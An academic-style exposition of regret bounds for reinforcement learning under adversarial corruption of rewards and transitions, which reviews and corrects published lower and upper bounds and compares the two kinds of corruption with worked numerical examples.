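Wu and colleagues state that for any C and any algorithm, there is an episodic MDP in which the regret after K episodes is at least of order CSA, provided that K ≥ 2CSA. Together with the noise term, this gives a lower bound of order √(SAK) + CSA for an algorithm that knows C. They assume non-negative rewards that add up to at most 1 per episode.

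After seeing the agent's action, their adversary may replace both the reward and the next state arbitrarily. It changes only what the agent observes, not the true state or reward. The agent then chooses its next action based on the false state, but the regret counts the true reward for that action. The distinction between observed and true values doesn't matter in the hiding attack, because the agent has already made all its useful choices by the time it sees the false reward.

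The abstract of *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* defines C as the number of corrupted episodes, but the authors' conference slides define it as the number of corrupted time steps. This difference doesn't affect the lower bound, because the adversary falsifies one reward in each episode it corrupts, so C corrupted episodes are also C corrupted steps and a total reward change of C. For an upper bound, the difference can reach a factor of H, because an adversary limited to C corrupted episodes can corrupt all H steps in each one.

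Wu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the bandit case, S = H = 1, using the two-case argument from the opening section. With one state and one step, the adversary can corrupt only the reward. The tree extends the argument to many states under the same assumptions, and their condition K ≥ 2CSA is stronger than necessary for the tree.

Their algorithm, Corruption Robust Monotonic Value Propagation (CR-MVP), comes close to this bound. It is optimistic, meaning that it gives every state-action pair the highest value the data allow and then chooses the action with the highest estimate. The estimate for a pair is its observed average reward, plus the estimated value of the next state, plus a bonus for uncertainty. CR-MVP caps the total at 1, the largest possible value.

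Part of the bonus covers ordinary noise and the rest covers corruption. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the main corruption term for a pair with n visits is

2 × min{2C/|n − C|, 1}.

At most C of the n observations are corrupted, so the possible error shrinks roughly as C/n. If every observed reward for a pair is 0, this term alone keeps the pair's estimate at the cap of 1 until n exceeds 5C. With C = 50, CR-MVP therefore keeps the estimate at 1 for at least 250 tries. The hiding argument requires 51, so the algorithm does the repeated testing that the lower bound makes necessary, but with a larger constant.

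The sum of the bonuses explains the upper bound. Over the first 5C visits to a pair they add up to order C. After that they decrease like C/n, and their sum over all later visits is of order C times a logarithm. With SA pairs, the total is CSA up to logarithmic factors. The full guarantee, which holds with high probability, is

Regret(K) ≤ order of √(SAK) + S²A + CSA,

again up to logarithms, including powers of log H.

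Wu and colleagues call their bounds tight, which is true of the corruption term, but the upper bound also has an S²A term that the lower bound lacks. This extra term is smaller than CSA when C exceeds S, and smaller than √(SAK) when K exceeds S³A. If C is below S and K is below S³A, the upper and lower bounds can differ by more than logarithmic factors. In the example with S = 10, A = 4 and C = 50, the extra term is 400 and the corruption term is 2,000, so the gap is unimportant.

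CR-MVP's bound is a large improvement on the one Lykouris and colleagues had obtained for episodic problems, which was of order C√(SAHK) + CS²A + C²SA. Once C reaches √K, the earlier bound exceeds K and so guarantees nothing, while CR-MVP's corruption term is then SA√K. However, Lykouris and colleagues didn't need to know C, and their adversary has to decide before each episode whether to corrupt it.

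Wei, Dann and Zimmert's √K + C regret bound is for a weak adversary, which Wu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. The relevant lower bound is therefore the one of order C from the weak version of the attack.

### If the learner does not know C

CR-MVP takes C as an input. Another hiding argument shows that an algorithm that doesn't know C must incur more regret against a strong adversary.

Suppose state-action pair u always gives reward 1/2, and pair v gives reward 0 in one MDP and 1 in another. An algorithm with regret of order √K on clean problems can try v only about √K times in the first MDP. In the second, the adversary changes v's reward to 0 at every try. The agent sees the same data as in the first MDP, so it again tries v only about √K times and loses 1/2 in almost all the remaining episodes. The adversary therefore causes a loss of order K with a corruption budget of order √K.

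Wu and colleagues express this trade-off as a condition on exponents. If an algorithm guarantees regret of order √K + K^α C^β for every C and K without knowing C, then α + β/2 ≥ 1. This is because the second term must be at least of order K when C = √K. The condition rules out √K + C but permits √K + C² and C√K. For bandits, Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves regret √(AK) + AC², up to logarithmic factors, without knowing C.

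A paper that reports a bound of √K + CSA for a strong adversary should state that the learner knows C, or at least an upper limit on it. If the limit is too high, the learner incurs extra regret guarding against corruption that never happens. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem because their adversary is weak.

### Falsified rewards are enough

The tree attack never alters a transition and changes only the reward observed at the leaf the agent chose. A strong adversary can therefore force a loss of order CSA by corrupting rewards alone, so the factor SA isn't evidence that corrupted transitions are worse than corrupted rewards.

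*Corruption-robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a related result for a learner that receives a fixed dataset in which an adversary has altered a fraction ε of the records. The result is for linear MDPs, whose rewards and transitions are linear in a known vector of d features. In the worst case, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at least order dε, even if the adversary changes only the rewards. A tabular MDP is a linear MDP with one feature per state-action pair, so d = SA. With ε = C/K, a shortfall of SA × C/K in each of K episodes would add up to CSA, the same order as in the tree.

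When the attack corrupts rewards, the choice of gap depends on the unit of C. If C is the total change in reward and the good pair gives a reward of Δ instead of 1, the adversary can hide the pair for C/Δ tries. Each wrong choice loses Δ, so Δ cancels, as it did for bandits. With 40 pairs, C = 50 and Δ = 0.1, the average loss is about 977, close to its value for Δ = 1, but the agent now needs about 20,000 episodes to dismiss every pair. Wang and colleagues' condition that the number of rounds exceed CA therefore suits a gap of constant size, and a small gap requires more rounds.

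If C counts corrupted episodes, the adversary can hide the good pair for only C tries, no matter how small the gap Δ is. The average loss is then Δ(N − 1)(C + 1)/2, which is about 99 for Δ = 0.1. Proving a lower bound of order CSA when C is counted this way requires a good pair that beats the others by a constant amount.

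## Adding the horizon: one hidden action at every stage

In the tabular tree, only one choice matters in each episode, and the agent makes it at a leaf. The horizon H has to be long enough for the agent to reach a leaf, but extending it further doesn't raise the loss. Ye and colleagues make the loss grow with H by hiding a separate good action at every stage (their word for a step of the episode) and giving the adversary a new budget at each one. Their adversary corrupts only transitions, not rewards.

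Their Theorem 4.2 covers problems with d ≥ 2 actions and H ≥ 3. Even if the learner knows the corruption level C, its expected regret is at least

(H − 2)(d − 1)C/64,

provided that K is at least of order dCH + H².

### Four states and a random moment of choice

The hard MDP has these transitions at every stage:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | any | choice with probability 1/H, otherwise start |
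| choice | the hidden action for that stage | high with probability 3/4, low with probability 1/4 |
| choice | any other | high with probability 1/4, low with probability 3/4 |
| high | any | high |
| low | any | low |

The only reward is 1 for being in "high" at the final stage. A wrong action in "choice" lowers the chance of that reward from 3/4 to 1/4, which reduces the expected reward by 1/2. The good action can't succeed with certainty, because the equal-support condition would then stop the adversary from altering its outcome.

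The agent passes through "choice" at most once per episode, since it can never leave "high" or "low". It can't be in "choice" at stage 1, and a choice at stage H comes too late to affect the reward. That leaves H − 2 stages at which a mistake lowers the reward.

The agent reaches "choice" at stage h with probability (1/H)(1 − 1/H)^(h−2), which is at least 1/(eH). With H = 12, this probability falls from 8.3% at stage 2 to 3.8% at stage 11, and about 58% of episodes contain a choice that matters. Neither the agent's actions nor the attack in the proof changes these probabilities, so the agent can't concentrate on one stage and has to learn what to do at all of them.

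The proof draws the hidden action at each stage independently and uniformly at random. With ten actions and H = 12 there are 10¹⁰ possible problems, and finding the good action at stage 5 does not help the agent at stage 6. If the same action were good at every stage, the agent could test some actions at early stages and others at late ones, then combine the results. A short calculation shows that it could keep its loss to order (d + H)C, up to logarithms, instead of dHC. The construction therefore needs a transition kernel that may differ from stage to stage.

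### Hiding the action at one stage

Whenever the agent takes the hidden action in "choice", the adversary swaps the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, so the action behaves like all the others. As in the earlier worked example, each swap uses 2 units of the likelihood-ratio budget. The adversary stops at a stage once that stage has less than 2 units left, so it can mask m = ⌊C/2⌋ tries per stage.

Lemma A.3 says that over the first dC/2 visits to "choice" at a given stage, the agent's expected loss is at least (d − 1)C/16. The proof runs the algorithm in a comparison problem in which every action leads to "high" with probability 1/4. The printed argument then goes as follows:

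1. By the pigeonhole principle, at least d/2 actions have an expected number of tries below C/2.
2. By Markov's inequality, each of these actions gets fewer than C/2 tries with probability at least 1/2. (The inequality says that a non-negative quantity with mean μ reaches t with probability at most μ/t.)
3. If the hidden action is one of them and gets fewer than C/2 tries, the algorithm can't distinguish the real problem from the comparison problem. It chooses wrongly on at least (d − 1)C/2 visits and loses (d − 1)C/4.
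4. The hidden action is among these d/2 actions with probability at least 1/2. Multiplying by this and by the probability from Markov's inequality gives (d − 1)C/16.

The pigeonhole step doesn't hold as printed. An agent that takes the d actions in turn tries each one exactly C/2 times in dC/2 visits, so no action is tried fewer than C/2 times. The Markov step fails too, because a mean just below C/2 shows only that the probability of reaching C/2 is below 1. For instance, an action that is tried ten times with probability 0.9 and otherwise never has a mean of nine tries, but it reaches ten far more than half the time.

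The lemma still holds, by the counting argument from the tabular bound. We run the algorithm in the comparison problem for dm visits to the stage, with all randomness fixed in advance, and list the actions in the order they reach m tries. If the jth action on the list is the hidden one, the agent has made at least (j − 1)m wrong choices by the time the adversary can no longer mask it. If the hidden action never reaches m tries, the agent makes at least (d − 1)m wrong choices.

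Averaging over the d possible positions gives (d − 1)m/2 wrong choices and a loss of (d − 1)m/4. For even C, this loss equals (d − 1)C/8, twice the lemma's bound. For any other C ≥ 2, rounding C/2 down to a whole number of swaps reduces it by less than half, so the loss is still above (d − 1)C/16.

The theorem allows any C > 0, but an adversary with C < 2 can't make even one swap. A smaller gap between the success probabilities fixes this. In their lower bound for offline learning, where the learner gets a fixed dataset, Ye and colleagues use success probabilities of 1/2 + η and 1/2 − η. A swap then requires corruption of 4η/(1 − 2η), and a wrong choice loses 2η. Applying the same count to the online problem gives a loss per stage of about (d − 1)C(1 − 2η)/4, ignoring rounding. This is (d − 1)C/8 at η = 1/4, and it approaches twice that as η shrinks. With a smaller η, each mistake loses less,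 but the adversary can mask many more tries. The agent also needs more visits to "choice" before the loss builds up, so K must be larger.

### Enough visits at every stage

The loss at a stage only materialises if the agent gets to "choice" often enough at that stage. Lemma A.4 says that it does so at least dC/2 times, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

K > edCH + 2e²H² ln(1/δ).

The expected number of visits is at least K/(eH). The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random terms strays from its mean, allows a shortfall of at most √(2K ln(1/δ)). This shortfall is at most K/(2eH) + eH ln(1/δ), which leaves at least K/(2eH) − eH ln(1/δ) visits. By the condition on K, this is at least dC/2.

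To add up the stages, the proof imagines that learning continues after episode K until every stage has had its dC/2 visits. Lemma A.3 then applies to all of them, and the proof subtracts whatever loss might fall after episode K. At each stage that is at most dC/4, and it arises with probability at most δ. The printed calculation is

Regret(K) ≥ (H − 2)(d − 1)C/32 − (H − 2)δdC/4.

With δ = 1/32, the subtraction is at most half of the leading term whenever d ≥ 2, so at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64 remains.

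Lemma A.3 gives (d − 1)C/16 per stage, so the leading term could have been twice as large. If C is even, the counting argument makes it four times as large, and the final bound becomes 7(H − 2)(d − 1)C/64. The published constant is therefore too small by a factor of at least seven, which weakens the theorem but does not invalidate it.

The proof averages over random hidden actions, so it shows that every algorithm has some instance on which it incurs this much regret. The theorem is stated less carefully, as if there were a single instance on which every algorithm must incur this regret.

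### Ten actions, twelve steps and a budget of 20

Take d = 10, H = 12 and C = 20. The adversary can mask ten tries at each of ten stages, and the proof needs 100 visits to "choice" at each stage. With δ = 1/32, the condition on K is

K > e × 10 × 20 × 12 + 2e² × 144 × ln 32 ≈ 6,524 + 7,375 ≈ 13,900.

The guaranteed regret is 10 × 9 × 20/64 ≈ 28.

The square root of 13,900 is about 118, so the published corruption term is only a quarter of √K in the shortest run the theorem covers, and √K is larger in longer runs. With the same d and H, the published term equals √K in the shortest permitted run only when C reaches about 185. That run has a K of about 68,000, and both terms are about 260.

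Most of this comes from loose constants. The counting argument gives a loss of 225 for C = 20, or 209 after subtracting for visits that might come too late. The smaller figure exceeds √K until K reaches about 44,000.

The requirement on K is also stricter than necessary. After 13,900 episodes, the expected number of visits is about 529 even at stage 11, where visits are rarest, and the proof needs only 100. A Chernoff bound is sharper than Azuma–Hoeffding for such rare events. If K = edCH, every stage has at least dC expected visits, and the probability of getting fewer than half the expected number is at most e^(−dC/8). Once dC is at least 28, this probability is below 1/32, so the H² term isn't needed. Here, 6,524 episodes are enough.

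On the other hand, √K alone understates the noise term. Each stage is like a bandit with d arms and roughly K/H rounds, so a version of the problem with a much smaller gap between actions forces a loss of order √(dK/H) per stage. Over H stages this adds up to √(dHK), or about 1,290 at K = 13,900, ignoring constants. In order of magnitude, the corruption term dHC exceeds √(dHK) when K is below dHC². The corruption bound also requires K to be at least of order dHC, so it matters most when K is between dHC and dHC², which here is between 2,400 and 48,000. A larger corruption budget C widens this range, because the upper end is C times the lower end.

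### Where the factor H comes from

In the theorem, C is the budget for each stage. As calculated earlier, the attack corrupts at most N = (H − 2)C/2 episodes, so the bound is (d − 1)N/32 in terms of N. This form follows by arithmetic from the published proof, but Ye and colleagues state their result only in terms of the budget per stage. In the example, N is 100 and the bound is still 28. If the horizon increases to 102 and N stays at 100, C falls to 2 and the bound doesn't change.

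The other units of corruption give the same regret of 28 with different formulas:

| How C counts the attack | C in the example | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, separately for each stage | 20 | (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64 |
| Likelihood ratio, summed over stages | 200 | (d − 1)C/64 |
| Corrupted episodes | 100 | (d − 1)C/32 |
| Total variation distance, summed over stages | 50 | (d − 1)C/16 |
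| H times the largest Bellman gap at the visited pair | 600 | (d − 1)C/(16H) |

In the last row, H moves to the denominator. The unit of corruption in that row adapts the one in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which takes the largest gap over all pairs because its adversary is weak. The bound in the table therefore doesn't apply to that paper's setting. Comparing upper and lower bounds there wouldn't settle the dependence on H either, because one of the tabular algorithms the paper builds on has a corruption term of SA times the budget times an unspecified power of H.

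A longer horizon also raises the loss by increasing the total reward available in an episode. Suppose "high" gives a reward of 1 at every stage, so an episode can be worth almost H. A wrong choice at stage h then loses the agent (H − h)/2 instead of 1/2, because it also misses the later rewards. On average over the stages that count, this multiplies the bound by (H − 1)/2. In the example, this factor is 5.5, so the published guarantee rises from 28 to about 155.

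The budget per stage and the reward scale each contribute a factor of H, and the two multiply:

| Budget | Total reward at most 1 | Total reward up to H |
|---|---|---|
| C at every stage | dHC | dH²C |
| N corrupted episodes in all | dN | dHN |

A paper that reports a factor of H² may therefore use the same attack as one that reports none. All of these factors are polynomial in H, whereas the dependence on H can be exponential when every transition may be adversarial.

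### If the agent chooses when to leave

The bound of (d − 1)N/32 has no factor of H because the agent reaches "choice" at random times and has a separate problem to solve at each stage, so the adversary has to divide its N swaps among these problems. The bound therefore doesn't show that the horizon is harmless whenever C counts corrupted episodes.

A small change to the MDP removes this limitation. Let the agent decide when to move from "start" to "choice", and make just one combination of stage and action good, out of d(H − 2). The agent can go straight to any combination, so they act like the arms of one large bandit, as the leaves of the tree did. The adversary can now spend all N swaps on the single good combination. By the same counting argument, the average loss is at least

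[d(H − 2) − 1]N/4,

provided that K ≥ d(H − 2)N. For d = 10, H = 12 and N = 100, this is 2,475 over at least 10,000 episodes. The same argument gives only 225 when the agent leaves "start" at random.

Ye and colleagues don't analyse this variant, but it shows that the horizon can multiply the loss per corrupted episode even when an episode is worth at most 1. If corruption is measured in their unit, the loss is still of order dHC, because all the swaps are now at one stage, where a budget of C allows only C/2 of them.

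This doesn't contradict the upper bound of Wu and colleagues, whose corruption term is SAN for N corrupted episodes. Their noise term of √(SAK) is possible only if the kernel is the same at every stage. When the kernel can vary, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues' lower bound is of order √(HSAK) for episodes worth at most 1. An algorithm for a fixed kernel can handle a varying one by treating each combination of state and stage as a separate state. This replaces S with HS, so the corruption term becomes HSAN, which is consistent with the larger loss.

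So anyone checking a claimed horizon factor needs to know the unit of C, whether the kernel may vary between stages, and whether the agent can choose the stage at which it acts.

### What d counts

Ye and colleagues describe the theorem as a lower bound for linear MDPs of dimension d, but in the proof d is the number of actions, which is close to the dimension but not equal to it.

In a linear MDP, a known feature vector φ(s,a) with D entries determines both the rewards and the transitions:

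Pₕ(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μₕ(s′) and Rₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θₕ.

The agent doesn't know μₕ or θₕ. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) also requires θₕ and the sum of μₕ(s′) over all next states to each have length at most √D. Without limits like these, rescaling the vectors could make two problems of the same dimension look very different.

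The standard embedding of a tabular MDP in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) uses one feature per state-action pair. Four states and d actions therefore give D = 4d features, or 40 in the example.

The four-state problem needs fewer features because the action matters only in "choice". Each feature vector has one entry for each action in "choice" and one for each of the other three states, so D = d + 3, or 13 in the example. The problem satisfies the conditions because every feature vector has length 1, the sum of μₕ(s′) over next states is a vector of ones with length √D, and θₕ has length at most 1.

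No choice of features could bring D below d. The features are fixed before the agent knows which action is good, so they have to work for all d possibilities. The success probabilities form a table with one row for each action and one column for each possible hidden action. Its entries are 3/4 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere, so its rank is d.

In terms of the linear dimension D, the published bound becomes (H − 2)(D − 4)C/64 for D ≥ 5. Ten dimensions allow seven actions, which reduces the guarantee in the example from 28 to about 19. With one feature for every state-action pair, they would allow only two actions, and the guarantee would be about 3. The theorem is stated for every dimension from 2 upwards, so dimensions 2 to 4 require a different construction. For larger D, the order HDC is correct and matches the corruption term of CR-OMLE, the algorithm in the same paper, up to logarithms.

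## Why corrupted transitions can cost more than corrupted rewards

Ye and colleagues' adversary hides a good action by altering only transitions, much as the adversary in the tabular tree does by altering only rewards. Researchers still tend to treat transition corruption as the harder problem. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes adversarial rewards as manageable "almost without price" but calls the problem very different when the adversary can also change the transition kernel. Whether transition corruption is harder depends on the benchmark and on the unit of C. The gap is large for some combinations of the two, but it vanishes or reverses for others.

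### How far one alteration moves a policy's value

Take a Markov policy π. Its occupancy measure qₕ(s,a) is the probability that π visits state s and takes action a at step h of the clean MDP. Let V(π) be its clean value and Vₖ(π) its value in the altered MDP of episode k. To compare them, replace one MDP by the other a step at a time. Let Wₕ be the average total reward of π when the first h steps follow the clean MDP and the rest follow the altered one. Then W₀ = Vₖ(π) and W_H = V(π), so

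V(π) − Vₖ(π) = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (W_H − W_{H−1}).

Wₕ and Wₕ₋₁ differ only at step h. In both cases the agent gets to (s,a) with probability qₕ(s,a), and the altered MDP governs everything afterwards. Hence

Wₕ − Wₕ₋₁ = Σ over (s,a) of qₕ(s,a) × {R(s,a) − Rₖₕ(s,a) + Σ over s′ of [P(s′|s,a) − Pₖₕ(s′|s,a)] Vₖ,ₕ₊₁(s′)},

where Vₖ,ₕ₊₁(s′) is the average reward that π still collects from s′ onwards in the altered MDP.

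A reward change enters this formula once, whereas a probability change multiplies all the later reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the later reward lies between 0 and H − h. Write ρₕ for the largest reward change at step h and τₕ for the largest total variation distance. Then

|V(π) − Vₖ(π)| ≤ Σₕ ρₕ + Σₕ (H − h) τₕ.

In a 100-step episode, changing one reward by 0.01 changes the value by at most 0.01. Shifting 0.01 of probability from one next state to another at the first step can change the value by 0.99, if one state leads to a reward of 1 at each of the 99 remaining steps and the other leads to none. The same shift changes the value by at most 0.5 at step 50 and has no effect at the last step. It also has no effect at any step where the two next states have the same value.

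Jin and colleagues reach a similar bound by comparing occupancy measures. They show that corrupting an episode's transitions changes the probability of visiting any one state by at most that episode's corruption, and that the total change across all states is at most H times the corruption. The values of the policies played therefore change by at most HCᵖ in total over K episodes. They define Cᵖ with the summed absolute difference instead of the total variation distance, so their bound is about twice as large as the one above.

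Both bounds overcount when the adversary alters every step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, study the same question for a learner whose model of the MDP is slightly wrong everywhere. They work with a discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of each later reward and gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ). If the model's rewards are wrong by up to ε and its transitions by up to τ in total variation, the classical bound on the error in a policy's value, known as the simulation lemma, is

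ε/(1 − γ) + γτ/(1 − γ)².

The transition term grows with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from this that reward error is mild by comparison.

Lobel and Parr's improvement comes from tracking the overlap between the true and modelled distributions over states. At each step at least a fraction 1 − τ of the overlap survives, so after t steps at least (1 − τ)ᵗ remains. The classical proof adds τ at every step instead, and eventually misplaces more than the whole probability. The corrected bound is

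1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − τ)),

and two states are enough to attain it. In the true MDP the first state pays 1 forever. In the model it pays 1 − ε and leaks with probability τ per step into a second state that pays nothing.

For H undiscounted steps with correct rewards, the same reasoning gives a bound of H − [1 − (1 − τ)^H]/τ. With H = 100 and τ = 0.01, this is 36.6, while adding up the losses from each step gives 49.5. With τ = 0.1, the bounds are 90 and 495, and the second is useless because no policy can earn more than 100.

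An adversary with a fixed total budget can therefore change the value more by using the whole budget at the first step than by spreading it evenly over an episode. Altering the transitions by 0.01 at each of 100 steps uses one unit of total variation and changes the value by at most 36.6. Using the whole unit at the first step can change the value by 99. One unit of reward corruption changes the value by 1, wherever the adversary uses it.

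### What a falsified reward leaves intact

A change in value isn't yet regret, because the learner may still be able to work out what to do. The occupancy measure explains why that is easier with falsified rewards. The value of a policy in episode k is

Vₖ(π) = Σₕ Σ over (s,a) of qₕ(s,a) Rₖₕ(s,a),

which is linear in q. The possible occupancy measures form a fixed set with two kinds of constraint. The probabilities at each step must sum to 1, and the probability of being in a state must equal the total flow into it from the previous step. The kernel appears in these constraints but the rewards don't.

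Jin and Luo (2020), in *Simultaneously Learning Stochastic and Adversarial Episodic MDPs with Known Transition*, use this to turn the MDP into a simpler game. In each episode the learner picks a point from the fixed set, the adversary picks a list of rewards, and the payoff is the inner product of the two. Online linear optimisation methods can handle this game even if the rewards follow no pattern. For this case they cite an earlier algorithm, O-REPS, whose regret, of order √(HSAK) up to logarithms, is optimal. Here S counts each step's states separately.

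The learner still has to estimate rewards it didn't see, which it does by importance weighting. Suppose that under its policy, it reaches a certain state and takes a certain action there with probability 0.2, and that the adversary has set the reward for that action to 0.6 in this episode. The learner records 0.6/0.2 = 3 if it takes the action in that state, and 0 otherwise. The average record is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is correct whatever reward the adversary chose, provided that it chose before the learner acted. To compute this estimate, the learner divides the observed reward by the probability of the visit, which an adversary that corrupts only rewards can't change.

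Jin and Luo also show that an algorithm of this kind can exploit a stable pattern in the rewards. They measure regret on the played sequence and define C as twice the total change in rewards, counting only the state and action with the largest change at each step. Ignoring other factors, they obtain regret of order log K without corruption and log K + √C with it.

The argument is easiest to follow in a bandit where every bad arm is worse by Δ. Let M be the average number of bad choices. Their algorithm keeps regret below a constant times √(M log K), again ignoring the number of arms. On the other hand, M bad choices must produce regret of at least ΔM − C, because corruption can excuse at most C of the loss. Putting the two together,

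ΔM − C ≤ constant × √(M log K).

So M is at most of order log K/Δ² + C/Δ. Substituting this into the first bound gives regret of order log K/Δ + √(C log K/Δ). In the exact version for bandits, the regret is at most 4U + 2√(UC), where U is a gap-dependent constant times log K. With U = 100 and C = 10,000, this bound is 2,400, so most of the corruption adds no regret on this benchmark. For the same run, regret measured against the clean problem could be higher by up to another 10,000.

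### What goes wrong when the visits change

Altered transitions make importance-weighted reward estimates wrong even when every reward the agent sees is correct. In the example, suppose the adversary cuts the probability of the visit from 0.2 to 0.05. The agent still divides by 0.2, so its average record falls to 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, although the reward is still 0.6. If the adversary instead raises the probability to 0.4, the average record rises to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

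The error is largest in states the learner seldom visits. If the learner reaches a state with probability 0.01, the adversary can reduce that probability to zero, and the average estimate of the reward there drops to zero too. A better policy might pass through that state in every episode, and the learner would then undervalue that policy by the whole reward there. Jin and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to extending earlier algorithms. The bias at a state is up to Cₖ/u, where Cₖ is the transition corruption in episode k and u is an upper estimate of the learner's probability of reaching the state. The analysis has to weight this bias by how often the best policy visits the state.

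*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* gives a more basic reason. If the kernel varies, a fixed policy no longer has a single occupancy measure. It may reach a state with probability near one in one episode and near zero in the next. The set of possible occupancy measures also varies, so methods that optimise over it no longer have a fixed set to work with. Policy-optimisation methods, which adjust the policy directly, are also affected because their analysis needs the benchmark's occupancy measure to stay fixed.

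Corrupted transitions bias the agent's estimates and also keep it from collecting the data it was seeking. If an adversary falsifies only the reward at the first of 100 steps, the agent still moves to the right state and gets 99 more uncorrupted observations. If the adversary instead diverts the agent at the first step, the agent spends the remaining 99 steps somewhere else. It may still learn about the states it visits, but not about the part of the MDP it meant to explore.

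How much regret this adds depends on the MDP. Suppose the first move leads to a state w with probability 0.01 and to a dead end otherwise, whatever the agent does. At w, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. A weak adversary has a budget of 1,000.

- If it alters transitions, it can close off w by shifting 0.01 of probability per episode, so it starves the agent of data about w for 100,000 episodes. In one of the two versions of the problem the agent's policy has the wrong action at w at least half the time. It loses 0.005 per episode against the clean benchmark, or 500 in all.
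- If it alters rewards, hiding the good action uses one unit per episode, and the attack ends after 1,000 episodes. The agent reaches w in about ten of them. A learner that tries each action 30 times at w would pick the wrong one with probability below one in a million, and the 30 bad tries lose 30.

Corrupting transitions does far more damage than corrupting rewards in this MDP, but it doesn't make the worst case over all MDPs any worse. A reward adversary can choose an MDP in which the agent always reaches w, where 1,000 units also force a loss of 500. Cutting off a state for many episodes doesn't produce a larger total loss, because a state that is easy to close off also contributes little to the clean value. If C counts corrupted episodes, transition corruption has no advantage even in this MDP, because a shift of 0.01 uses as much budget as replacing the whole kernel.

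### The contrast on the played sequence

The clearest formal difference between the two kinds of corruption appears when the benchmark is the best fixed policy on the MDPs as actually played. Jin and colleagues prove that an algorithm that knows Cᵖ has regret of at most order

HS√(AK) + HS⁴A + CᵖHS⁴A,

up to logarithms. Reward corruption appears nowhere in the bound, so the adversary may choose every reward in every episode. Transition corruption enters in full, multiplied by HS⁴A. A further construction, which runs copies of the algorithm with different guesses of Cᵖ, removes the need to know it and keeps the order √K + Cᵖ.

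The algorithm compensates for the biased estimates by adding a bonus that encourages the learner to visit states where the bias could be large. The ideal bonus would be Cₖ/u, but the learner doesn't know Cₖ, the amount of corruption in episode k. It does know that one episode can contain at most 2H of corruption, so the adversary can reach that maximum in at most Cᵖ/(2H) episodes.

The algorithm therefore sorts episodes by the size of u into bands, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, and so on. It gives a bonus of 4H/u, twice the largest possible bias, only in the first Cᵖ/(2H) episodes of each band. With H = 10 and Cᵖ = 200, the bonus is 40/u in ten episodes per band. Under the learner's own estimate of the kernel, its policy visits the state with probability at most u, so each bonus adds at most 40 to its expected total, and each band adds at most 400, or 2Cᵖ. There are about log₂(SK) bands,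 so the total over all states is of order SCᵖ log K.

The learner must also widen its confidence intervals for the kernel by a multiple of Cᵖ/n after n visits, much as corruption-robust bandit algorithms do for rewards. It also needs a different regulariser, the term that stops its policy from changing too abruptly, because the usual one lets the variance of the estimates grow when actual visits exceed u.

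The coefficient HS⁴A is 400,000 when S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, while regret can't exceed 10K. So, ignoring constants and logarithms, the corruption term is informative only when K exceeds 40,000Cᵖ. The theorem shows that a linear dependence on Cᵖ is enough, but it gives a poor estimate of the actual loss in a problem of this size.

If the rewards also follow a stable pattern and the transition corruption Cᵖ is known, Jin and colleagues obtain regret of order U + √(UCʳ) + Cᵖ, where Cʳ is the reward corruption, U depends on the reward gaps, and other factors, omitted here, multiply the last term. Quadrupling Cʳ therefore doubles the second term, while quadrupling Cᵖ quadruples the third.

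At least on long horizons, no algorithm can avoid a regret term that grows with Cᵖ. Jin and colleagues cite a lower bound of order min{n, √(2^H n)} for n episodes with arbitrary transitions. An adversary can use the construction behind this bound in the first Cᵖ/(2H) episodes, then set all later rewards to 0 so that the learner cannot make up the early loss. The regret is then at least of order Cᵖ/H, provided that 2^H is at least about Cᵖ/H. By contrast, when only the rewards are corrupted, √K regret with polynomial factors is possible at any level of corruption.

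But a large Cᵖ need not mean large regret if the adversary always corrupts the same step. Suppose one known step of the episode is fully adversarial and the kernel is fixed at all the others. Cᵖ can then be of order K, which makes a bound of √K + Cᵖ useless, but *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* gives an algorithm with regret of about HSA√K. The algorithm keeps a separate occupancy measure for each possible outcome of the adversarial step. These conditional measures stay the same from episode to episode, and the learner only has to estimate the part that varies.

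### Against the clean MDP

When the benchmark is the best clean policy, altered rewards also increase regret, because a learner that adapts to false rewards falls behind that policy. The remaining difference between corrupted rewards and corrupted transitions depends on the unit used to measure corruption.

| Adversary and unit | Extra loss from rewards alone | Extra loss from transitions alone |
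|---|---|---|
| Weak; C in units of reward or of total variation, rewards up to 1 per step | At most 2C | At least (H − 1)C/2 |
| Strong; C corrupted episodes, total reward at most 1 | Order CSA | Order CSA |
| Weak; C is H times the largest Bellman gap, total reward at most 1 | At least about C/2 | At least about 0.18C |

In the first row, corrupted transitions can cause more regret than corrupted rewards, by a factor of order H. The reward entry follows from Jin and colleagues' theorem. When Cᵖ = 0, their algorithm's regret bound has no corruption term on the played sequence, and changing to the clean benchmark adds at most twice the reward corruption. For the transition entry, suppose the agent starts with two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at each of the H − 1 remaining steps, and the other leads to a state that gives no reward. For C episodes, the adversary sends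 both actions to the state with no reward. The agent can't tell which action is better, so for at least one choice of the better action it loses at least (H − 1)C/2. With H = 100 and C = 50, transition corruption forces a loss of at least 2,475, while reward corruption adds at most 100 to the ordinary regret from learning.

Jin and colleagues don't draw this comparison, and the difference depends partly on how corruption is counted. One unit of probability at the first step controls 99 units of later reward, so the same nominal budget lets the transition adversary affect far more reward. If C counts corrupted episodes instead, a reward adversary can remove all 99 rewards in each episode it corrupts, and it forces the same loss of 2,475.

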